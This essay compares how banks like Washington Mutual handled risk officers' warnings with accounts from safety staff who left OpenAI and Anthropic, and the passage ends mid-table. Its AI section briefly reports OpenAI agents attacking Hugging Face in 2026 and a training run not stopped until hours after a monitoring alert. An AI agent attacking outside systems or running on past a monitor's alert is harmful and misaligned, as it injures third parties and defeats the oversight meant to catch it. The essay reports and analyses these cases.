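| Late 2006 | House prices stop climbing |
| September 2007 | WaMu ends subprime lending |
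| April 2008 | Killinger fires Cathcart |
| September 2008 | Regulators seize the bank |

Killinger's March 2005 email is the clearest evidence that either bank overrode a warning. He told Vanasek that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market and that the signs were typical of a bubble. He also listed "our need to grow the balance sheet" among the pressures that would make the coming period difficult. Vanasek replied that he could not agree more. Three months later, Killinger asked the board for more subprime lending.

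Killinger may still have doubted that the danger applied to his own bank. In October 2005 he wrote to Steve Rotella, WaMu's president, that Long Beach could gain significant market share "when the industry implodes". He apparently expected a crash but thought WaMu would come out of it ahead.

Killinger testified in 2010 that WaMu had soon put most of the expansion on hold. The subcommittee rejected this, though its own figures partly support him. The three riskier kinds of loan rose from 19% of WaMu's mortgage business in 2003 to 55% in 2004, before the board had seen the strategy, and the share then stayed almost level through 2006. But in June 2006 Killinger still told the board that the bank would "significantly increase" such lending, which is hard to reconcile with a pause. *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010) partly credits tighter risk controls for a fall in new subprime loans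 that year, so the risk function had some influence.

Vanasek (2010), in *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, recalls that other managers at WaMu defended every loosening of lending standards as necessary to meet competition. Loan originators constantly threatened to leave for Countrywide, a rival lender, if WaMu turned down their applications. In 2004 Vanasek urged Killinger to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement renouncing practices such as lending subprime borrowers the whole price of a house. He admitted that the bank would lose market share, and he never got a reply.

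Vanasek also says he heard endlessly at WaMu that American house prices had never fallen nationwide. People who believed this had grounds to doubt anyone who forecast falling prices, including an economist or a loan salesman. Some resistance came from WaMu's external auditor, which made Vanasek cut a $1.8 billion reserve for bad loans by $500 million because accounting practice tied reserves to recent losses, which were low.

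### "Dr. Doom" and the regulatory burden

Vanasek told the subcommittee that his predictions of a housing collapse had earned him the nickname "Dr. Doom". He told a senator that he had urged caution "constantly" and that people had listened "very seldom". In the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*, one bank examiner reports that colleagues mocked him as "the housing 'bubble' boy", and another complains that people called critics of subprime loans "chicken little". These names are the nearest thing in the WaMu evidence to a role discount, because the people who used them treated a forecast as a trait of the forecaster. But Vanasek's colleagues were reacting to what he predicted and how often he predicted it, and they might have given the same nickname to an accountant who made the same predictions as often.

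At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive rallied thousands of managers with the advertising slogan "The Power of Yes". Vanasek spoke next and told them the slogan needed to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No". Many in the audience thought this was very risky for his career. He showed the courage that Nemeth finds missing in assigned critics, but his warning did not slow the lending.

Vanasek's colleagues may have thought his record justified discounting his warnings. He wrote in his September 2004 memo that people had warned of a housing bubble so often that everyone now tended to ignore the warnings. Prices kept climbing for about two more years, so a colleague keeping score in early 2006 would have counted all of his warnings as false alarms. That count would have been misleading because bad loans take time to fail. In January 2005, credit officers had told the board that losses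 would lag by several years, and a chart in their presentation showed losses peaking in 2007. When a danger builds this slowly, nobody can calculate a useful false-alarm rate in time to act on it.

The Seattle Times' *Reckless strategies doomed WaMu* (2009) describes an internal newsletter of October 31, 2005, in which Melissa Martinez, the bank's chief compliance and risk oversight officer, told risk managers to stop acting as a "regulatory burden" on lending and become a "customer service" that supported the bank's five-year growth plan. Dale George, then a senior credit-risk officer in California, recalled a staff meeting soon afterwards whose tone suggested to him that perhaps he should hold off on downgrading the next loan he reviewed. When a risk officer holds back in this way, the warning never reaches the executives who might discount it.

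In early 2006 WaMu gave each division's risk chief two bosses, Cathcart and the head of the division. Cathcart described placing risk managers inside the business units as his own reform in his written statement, but he testified that the double reporting was Killinger's policy and that he would have preferred them to report only to him. Cheryl Feltgen, whose previous job had been in marketing, became risk chief of the home loans division. Growth counted for 35% of her 2007 performance review and risk management for 25%, and her goals included selling $32 billion of subprime loans. She passed on to her risk staff the division president's message that "we are all in sales".

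Feltgen told investigators that Cathcart, the chief risk officer, was "not well respected" and lacked "a strong voice". She said the president of home loans did have a strong voice and acted more like her boss. Her description could mean that colleagues discounted Cathcart's warnings because warning was his job, but it fits equally well with his having lost control of his staff's bonuses. Cathcart had objected when the bank tied those bonuses more closely to each division's results. The head of human resources sent him to Killinger, Killinger sent him to Rotella, and the change went ahead.

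Further down the hierarchy, Diane Kosch checked loan quality at Long Beach. She told the subcommittee that colleagues treated good quality controllers like "black sheep" because they got in the way of bonuses for volume. When she tried to stop a bad loan, managers often approved it anyway. "Confessions of a risk manager", which The Economist published in August 2008, gives a similar account from an anonymous risk manager at a large bank. Traders there thought the risk department earned the bank nothing and could block their deals. Its staff often had misgivings but found them hard to defend against a team that had spent weeks on a proposal, and they ended up approving marginal deals. In both accounts, a risk officer's objection was unwelcome because it might stop the business, and that would have been so even if everyone had believed it.

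Risk officers could also put business first. Federal regulators issued guidance in October 2006 that lenders should check whether borrowers could afford their payments after a low introductory rate expired. A WaMu analyst calculated that applying the guidance to all loans would cut lending volume by 33%. In March 2007 Cathcart cited this figure in arguing for "holding off on implementation" until the bank had to act for regulatory or public relations reasons.

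### A fraud report and a halt to loan sales

Unlike a housing forecast, a warning about loan fraud can be checked against the loan files. In 2005, WaMu's risk staff investigated two Los Angeles-area offices, Downey and Montebello, whose heads had won repeated awards for loan volume. Of the loans that colleagues had referred to them as suspicious, the investigators confirmed fraud in 58% of one head's and 83% of the other's. A wider review of 129 files found fraud or suspicious activity in 42%. Feltgen took the findings to the president of home loans that November and told the team that people were "taking this very seriously".

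The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that managers disciplined anyone over the report or told the bank's regulators about it. Vanasek, who had received an earlier summary, retired in December, and nobody told Cathcart. Both loan officers kept winning sales trips to Hawaii. In 2007 a mortgage insurer complained about one of them, and WaMu's investigators found fraud in 62% of the files they sampled. The president of home loans told them he thought someone had dealt with the matter in 2005. Those who had the report did not have to act on it. Disbelief explains little of their failure to do so, since by Feltgen's own account managers took the report seriously.

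WaMu's lawyers had more success two years earlier, in 2003, when they stopped Long Beach from bundling its loans into securities for investors until it fixed its problems. A team under Fay Chapman, the general counsel, reviewed 4,000 of the waiting loans and found only about 950 fit to sell. The halt was expensive, with unsold loans growing by about $1 billion a month to nearly $5 billion, but the bank did not resume the sales until 2004. Many of the old faults then came back.

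Chapman told The Seattle Times that she and other executives had also "argued vociferously" against WaMu's earlier move into making loans in order to sell them. They couldn't stop it, and Killinger backed the executives who were making money from it. Since objections from people who weren't risk officers also failed at WaMu, the risk officers' job title is a less convincing explanation for why theirs did. Chapman, who could only argue against the earlier move, got her way later when her department had the power to stop the sales.

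### Keeping Cathcart away from the board

When Cathcart arrived, he had extensive contact with the board and presented to it every six months. As losses mounted in 2007, he began to contradict his colleagues in front of outsiders. He told investigators that he had interrupted a board presentation to say that its loss figures were out of date and actual losses would be much higher. He also corrected an optimistic figure on a call with investment bankers. Management reprimanded him and told him to leave discussions of credit to another manager.

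Senior managers then stopped sending him board papers in advance and dropped him from the agenda. In February 2008 he told a director that he could no longer do his job. Around the same time, he discovered that Killinger had given old loss figures to the head of the bank's main regulator, and he gave current ones to one of the regulator's officials. Killinger found out, was upset, and fired him in April. Regulators seized WaMu on September 25 and sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion.

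Much of this is Cathcart's own account, and he had a reputation to defend. If he is right, the executives seem to have kept him out of the room because they feared that directors, bankers and regulators would believe him, which is the opposite of discounting him. They would have had no need to exclude him if they had thought the board would dismiss him as a professional pessimist. The directors, meanwhile, were like the manager in the worked example who hears nothing from a careful officer and concludes that the danger has fallen.

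### The banks that nobody investigated

Parliament and Congress examined these two banks because they failed. Nobody was likely to go through a surviving bank's emails to see how often its risk officer had predicted disaster. Studying only the failures can be badly misleading. In the worked example, an inquiry into only the 100 dangerous launches would show that the careful officer had warned before 90 of them and the habitual objector before 95. The objector would look like the better judge, because the inquiry would leave out the objector's 1,520 false alarms and the careful officer's 190.

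WaMu's collapse alone therefore can't show which kind of officer Vanasek was. His memos are better evidence in his favour because they gave reasons colleagues could check at the time, such as house prices outrunning incomes and the number of exceptions to lending policy. The memos also have dates, which makes them more reliable than testimony from 2009 and 2010, when everyone knew what had happened and every witness had an interest in appearing to have foreseen it.

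Rotella had joined WaMu from JPMorgan Chase, which survived the crisis. In an October 2005 email to Killinger, he recalled that Chase had also expanded into subprime and similar loans as fast as it could, until colleagues in its investment bank, a different part of the business, "stopped us from going too far". He mentioned this in passing while arguing for more subprime lending at WaMu.

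## What studies of many banks found about strong and weak risk functions

Researchers have compared many banks, including ones that survived the crisis, to find out whether a strong risk function protects a bank. They have worked mainly from annual filings, which name senior executives and give the pay of the top five but rarely record what anyone warned about.

### Measuring a risk officer's standing

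Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used such filings to score 72 American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. These were the publicly listed companies among the hundred largest at the end of 2007, and they held 78% of the banking system's assets. Their score, the risk management index, combines six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009.

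| Component | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank had a chief risk officer (CRO) or someone with an equivalent company-wide job | 80.6% |
| The CRO was an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The CRO was among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance | 30.7% |
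| That committee met more often than the average bank's | 43.9% |

The pay figure leaves out the CRO's shares and options, because an officer who gains from them may not want to restrain the traders. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that any other CRO earned slightly less than the fifth. They used principal component analysis, which sets the weights so that one score captures as much of the difference among banks as possible. The weights depend on which features tend to occur together, not on how well they predict losses.

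In 1994, 40% of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer (CRO). By 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. The researchers define the role broadly, including chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with a company-wide remit. Washington Mutual, a savings institution outside the sample, had a CRO throughout its expansion into subprime lending.

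A vacancy can be just as misleading, because it may mean that nobody cares much about risk or that the chief executive has taken charge of it. JPMorgan Chase had one of the highest scores for 2005 and 2006. Its CRO then retired, and American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reported that the chief executive, James Dimon, was doing the job himself until the bank found a successor. JPMorgan survived the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank went without a CRO for about eight months of 2022 and failed in March 2023.

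### Higher scores and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of its trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. They call this tail risk. The average bank's shares lost 4.7% on such a day. The researchers compared each bank's tail risk with its score from the year before, adjusting for size, profitability, capital and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, the correlation between score and tail risk is close to zero, because large banks tend to have both stronger risk functions and greater tail risk, which hides any benefit.

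The table gives the difference in tail risk that goes with a score one standard deviation higher. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong in fewer than 5% of cases.

| Comparison | Tail risk | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks, 2007 and 2008 | 10.6% lower | 1% |
| Between banks, 1995 to 2010 | 5.4% lower | 5% |
| Same bank in different years, 1995 to 2010 | 13.2% lower | 5% |

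For the average bank, a 13.2% reduction means losing about 4.1% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%. But few banks changed that much. In one regression, a bank's identity and other characteristics accounted for 95% of the variation in the score, so most of the variation was between banks.

For the crisis years, Ellul and Yerramilli used scores from 2005 and 2006, before the losses arrived. Higher-scoring banks went on to have fewer bad loans and better share returns. Each standard deviation increase in score was also associated with a return on assets higher by 89% of the average, a figure inflated partly by unusually low profits. They warn against expecting effects this large in normal times. When they added ten investment firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, the results for share returns and tail risk held.

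In a July 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that high-scoring banks held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. But in the 2012 version, neither association is significant once they account for how heavily the very largest banks were involved. The evidence that high-scoring banks lost less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they avoided the securities at the centre of the crisis.

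Banks whose risk functions scored high had better share returns during the financial crisis, in 2007 and 2008, but not in other years. A chief executive who watched the share price during the boom would have seen little reason to strengthen the risk function, and some reason to override a risk officer, even one whose warnings seemed entirely believable.

### Did strong risk officers make banks cautious?

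A bank whose leaders dislike risk may both lend carefully and pay its CRO well. Its score would then predict smaller losses even if nobody listened to the CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had lower scores over the following decade and did not raise their scores more than other banks did. Their attitude to risk apparently persisted after the crisis.

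Comparing a bank with itself in other years removes the influence of any attitude that stays constant, and the association remains. But a new chief executive could cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year. The researchers therefore needed something that changed a bank's score without otherwise affecting its risk, and they chose how much other banks of similar size had raised their scores between 1998 and 2000. A bank may imitate how its peers organise themselves, and their reorganisations should not directly affect its losses years later.

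When the researchers predicted scores in this way, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 13% lower tail risk between 2001 and 2010. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the peers' changes barely pass the usual test of whether they predict a bank's score well enough. Banks of similar size also face similar rules and markets, so these changes may also have been linked to later losses in ways other than through the score.

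Another method predicts each bank's score from its own history. It implies that the same increase would cut tail risk by more than half, which is hard to believe. The estimate passes its main validity check with a p-value of 1, which econometricians usually take as a sign that the check isn't working. In a January 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli used a model in which risk and controls influence each other, and the estimated effect was smaller. They think both explanations matter in practice, and conclude only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot account for the whole association, which seems about right.

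It is also unclear how much the CRO contributed to these results. The researchers replaced the index with two separate measures, one of the CRO's relative pay and one of the board committee's experience and activity. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the CRO, while fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with a more experienced and active committee. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone had a significant association with tail risk. A highly paid CRO may achieve little without directors who understand finance and meet often enough to hear the warnings.

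A 2009 study by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, which Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found that lenders had lower mortgage default rates when their risk managers received a larger share of the total pay going to top executives.

### Access to the board and influence with colleagues

A CRO who reports only to the chief executive depends on that person to pass on bad news. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, summarise a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a board risk committee made no difference. This gives some support to the view that Washington Mutual's directors should have heard more from their CRO. But boards that insist on hearing from the CRO directly may also be unusually careful in other ways, which could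 explain the better returns.

The result for committees conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's less than it first appears to, because they measured how experienced and active a committee was, and a bank can have an inexperienced, inactive one.

Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School asked risk officers about their work between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crunch. Her paper, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, draws on surveys and more than fifty interviews at fifteen large international banks. All the risk functions had to make sure that the business followed the rules, but many chief risk officers also wanted to help plan its strategy. These aims conflicted. An officer who relied too heavily on regulators could lose credibility with colleagues, and one who concentrated on giving advice could become less effective at enforcing the rules. Some officers complained that compliance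 projects produced a large bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk.

Mikes found that eight of the fifteen CROs were highly involved in strategy. They reported to the chief executive or had influence with the board and chairman, but had gained their influence in different ways. Four had built detailed models of each business's profit after allowing for its risks, and had got senior managers to use the figures when committing money. The other four were more sceptical of models. They relied on long experience of what can go wrong, and made frequent trips into the "bowels of the organization" to learn about risks that are hard to quantify. One other bank had the models, but its CRO had comparatively little say in strategy, so technical skill was evidently not enough to gain influence.

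Colleagues knew that warning was part of the job for all fifteen of these CROs, yet some had far more influence than others. So even if colleagues discounted warnings because of the role, they did not ignore every CRO. Mikes thinks a CRO's influence over the business depends on the quality and credibility of the CRO's insights, which regulators cannot supply. On that view, moving the CRO to a better place on the organisation chart would have a limited effect.

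Mikes relied heavily on what CROs reported about themselves, and they may have exaggerated their own importance. The interviews ended in June 2007, so they can't show which banks came through the crisis best. Some CROs may also have become influential by telling the business what it wanted to hear.

### Risk officers who encouraged risk

Sociologists have argued that CROs made banks take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why American banks bought so many new, complex and untested derivatives while appointing CROs. They studied the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that hired a CRO went on to use more of these derivatives.

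Part of the explanation is that CROs arrived aiming to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit after an allowance for the risk taken, and derivatives looked like a good way to do it. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs had "rebranded themselves". Banks had kept a cushion between the risk they took and the most they were allowed to take. CROs came to see this cushion as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to bring risk up to the limit. Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, likewise describes risk experts as trying to secure a place in managing the bank for its shareholders. Their interest in being useful to the business may therefore have conflicted with their interest in restraining it, a tension Mikes's interviewees described.

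The other part is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Once a bank had appointed a CRO, its managers could feel that it had dealt with risk, and they relaxed. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden, which fits CROs who promoted derivatives. Under moral licensing, though, even a conscientious CRO makes a bank less safe, because everyone else stops watching for risk.

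Managers affected by licensing take more risks because they expect someone else to warn them. This can cause harm before the CRO has warned about anything, even in a bank where everyone trusts the CRO, and that trust may make it worse. A role discount takes effect later, when managers ignore a warning they have received. A company could have both problems if its staff relied on the risk function to worry about risks and then dismissed its warnings because warning is its job.

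Cause and effect are hard to separate here, as they are with the risk management index. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with large derivatives businesses tended to score higher on the index, perhaps because they needed more risk staff. A bank that planned to expand its derivatives trading would have had good reason to hire a CRO first, which would make the CRO look responsible for the expansion. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing more money, since banks use some of them to protect themselves. Derivatives holdings could therefore rise after a bank hired a CRO even though, among banks that already had one, those with a well-paid CRO and an active board committee lost less in a crisis.

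### A law that forced banks to appoint risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the crisis, created conditions closer to an experiment. The act and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Some banks therefore made appointments they might not otherwise have made, which reduces the worry that only cautious banks hire risk officers.

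Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks of the required size that already complied, measuring how much their shares' daily volatility changed after the act. If other events affected both groups equally, any difference between the changes would be due to the new committee or officer.

Fourteen banks had to add a committee. Their risk fell after the act, but so did risk at the 38 banks that already had one, and the difference was not significant. A separate comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also found no effect.

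Only four banks had to add a CRO. Their risk rose by 23% of the typical bank's volatility compared with the 19 that already had one. That seems to support the sociologists, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Four banks are also too few to show either that appointing a CRO raises risk or that it makes no difference. The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that either the committee or the CRO affects risk.

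The simplest explanation is that banks filled the posts without giving the new people any power. Banks did use the word "risk" more in their filings, from an average of 170 times for 2005 to 322 times for 2015. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that even the risk committees that financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

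Alternatively, the new officers may have done useful work that does not appear in an average, if some banks found they were taking too much risk and others found they could safely take more. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, also find that setting up a committee does not lower a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, because a board with good reason to trust its controls may sensibly take more risk. This is a fair point about banks, but it makes the theory hard to test with volatility data alone.

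The law made it possible to test whether having a chief risk officer matters, while Ellul and Yerramilli mainly tested the effect of the officer's importance within the bank. Together, the studies suggest that appointing a chief risk officer with low pay and little influence would do little good, even though it would satisfy a rule requiring one.

### Why standing does not reveal motive

Rank and pay can help a risk officer in several ways. A senior officer can reach the chief executive without going through a manager who might soften the message. Colleagues may take the officer's judgment more seriously, and the officer may be able to block a deal that colleagues still want. If banks with senior risk officers lose less, any of these could be the reason. We can't tell from the statistics whether a bank used to disbelieve its risk officer or used to believe the officer and go ahead anyway.

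Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime and similar loans but could not restrain the managers. A dataset like Ellul and Yerramilli's would record his job title, rank and salary, but not whether the managers thought he was a professional worrier or agreed with him and wanted the business anyway.

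A bank might also promote a risk officer because it already believes that person's warnings. The officer's high standing would then result from credibility, and giving the same title and salary to a less trusted officer would not have the same effect.

Comparing CROs with one another also has a drawback for studying the role discount, because warning is part of every CRO's job. The filings contain no similar objections from loan officers or salespeople to compare with the CROs' objections.

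## What safety staff who left OpenAI and Anthropic said about their warnings

People who left OpenAI and Anthropic have described in posts, essays and interviews what executives did with their warnings. Bank filings don't record how executives responded to warnings. The twelve people discussed here left between 2024 and 2026. Some resigned and some were fired. Not all of them worked in safety, so their accounts allow a rough comparison between people whose job was to warn and people with other jobs.

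### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. He wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

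According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. A shortage like this can also weaken a team's later warnings, because the team can't run the experiments that would make those warnings convincing. An executive may then be right that the evidence is weak, even though the company's own choices are the reason.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer note, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Agreeing in public is easy, but Altman's reply at least didn't treat the criticism as something the safety team always says.

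Altman came closer to that in 2026, when he explained to the New Yorker why so many safety researchers had left. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he said his "vibes" did not fit a lot of "traditional A.I.-safety stuff". The remark is about a whole field's outlook rather than a particular finding, so the attitude behind it could lead him to discount warnings because they come from safety staff. But he could dislike the outlook and still take a test result seriously.

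Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. That August he told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His complaint is mainly that the company kept warnings from reaching the public, so it is weak evidence of whether executives believed them.

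OpenAI's exit terms could also keep warnings from the public. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the terms embarrassed him, and OpenAI then dropped them. Nemeth's argument about courage applies here, since someone who expects to lose that much money for the freedom to criticise is probably sincere. But Kokotajlo showed this courage as he was leaving, when he no longer had any influence inside the company.

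In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They wrote that AI companies know a good deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it, while confidentiality agreements stop employees from doing so. They asked companies to do four things:

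- drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter describes the problem as staff lacking channels to raise concerns and being afraid to speak, so its requests would do little when a company hears a warning and overrides it.

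The same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, gave his account in a podcast interview. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had written an internal memo about the company's security and raised the matter with the board, and human resources then gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him this was a reason for his dismissal. The company also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. OpenAI has since said that the concerns he took to the board did not lead to his departure.

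Aschenbrenner said in the interview that human resources had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. By that account, they dismissed the warning because of what he said, not because warning was his job. He worked on alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), not on protecting the company from spies. He also said that the company had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". The board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 had set safety-minded directors against the chief executive, and executives may afterwards have seen the safety staff as a faction. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises Aschenbrenner as saying that personnel changes and some "reprioritization" followed that November. Executives who see a team as political opponents may ignore its findings as thoroughly as those who see its members as professional worriers.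 But such distrust comes from a particular quarrel, so it could fade or never arise at another company.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, led a team that considered policies to help both the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. OpenAI offered to support his later work and moved his team's members to other departments. If Brundage was right about the leaders, they agreed with his assessment but kept developing the technology.

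### Three departures in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter describes values being overridden, but only in general terms. It doesn't name a warning that anyone rejected, so there is nothing specific to check against the company's conduct.

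Zoë Hitzig had a much more specific objection. She resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. An economist, she had spent two years there as a researcher, working on how the company built and priced its models and on some early safety policies. In a New York Times essay she wrote of "deep reservations" about the plan, including "a potential for manipulating users", as quoted in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. She worried that a company dependent on advertising will come under growing pressure to exploit what people confide to a chatbot. OpenAI says in its published principles that the ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. Hitzig mainly questioned whether the company would keep such promises when it needed revenue, and launching the ads can't settle that either way.

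OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its head of product policy, in January. Tech Brew (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child exploitation. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". The timing alone is weak evidence that she was fired for her objections, because a senior policy executive is likely to have opposed something in the months before any dismissal.

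### A warning from someone who trained models

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on methods for training AI models, not on safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and explained his concerns in a long post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were going ahead anyway, "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible.

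Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that worry about the risks tends to rise with an employee's seniority. In his view, companies carry on because they are under commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead. Nolan's article includes no official response from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the industry to slow down.

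This is hard to reconcile with a simple role discount. If executives ignored warnings mainly because they came from safety staff, a warning from someone who built the models should have had more effect, and senior people would not be expressing the same fear. Marks describes a company that believes the warning but carries on because stopping alone seems worse. In the worked example's terms, its leaders accept a frightening value of p but disagree about what waiting would achieve, since a rival might launch the same thing a few months later.

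However, Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about AI in general. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think that the red team exaggerates a fault in next week's release. Their agreement is therefore evidence that people at Anthropic don't discount the general warning, which everyone there has heard many times, but it doesn't show how managers treat a particular finding. Hubinger and Marks are also safety staff, so their agreement alone doesn't show what decision-makers think. Marks's remark about seniority does, if he is right, but he offered it as an observation, not a count.

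### David Robinson on the pace of launches

A month later, in October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the safety team's work on transparency. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. These roles put him in an unusually good position to see what happens to safety findings just before a release.

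Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. He did not write that colleagues had brushed him aside, and he called them smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

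A longer retelling in Chinese, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds two points. Robinson wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. He also could not recall a colleague with practical experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Both complaints are about resources, and a company short of time and expertise can have nobody free to act on warnings even if it believes them all.

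The essay also describes a failure at OpenAI in 2026 in which a monitoring system raised an alert about a model in training, but people did not manually stop the run until two and a half hours later. Nobody could have attributed that alert to a safety officer's temperament. Staff may still have learned to ignore such alerts if most were false, or they may not have had clear instructions about what to do. Either explanation could apply equally to warnings from people.

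An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that OpenAI had shelved a launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

### The three employees whom OpenAI fired

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the time of Robinson's resignation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the software company Hugging Face that July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Both also worked on monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*,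 reports that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct and several breaches of its information-handling rules, but did not disclose details.

The three gave their version of events in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

| Employee | Reason the employee reports receiving | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
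| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, later asked for the access to end, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

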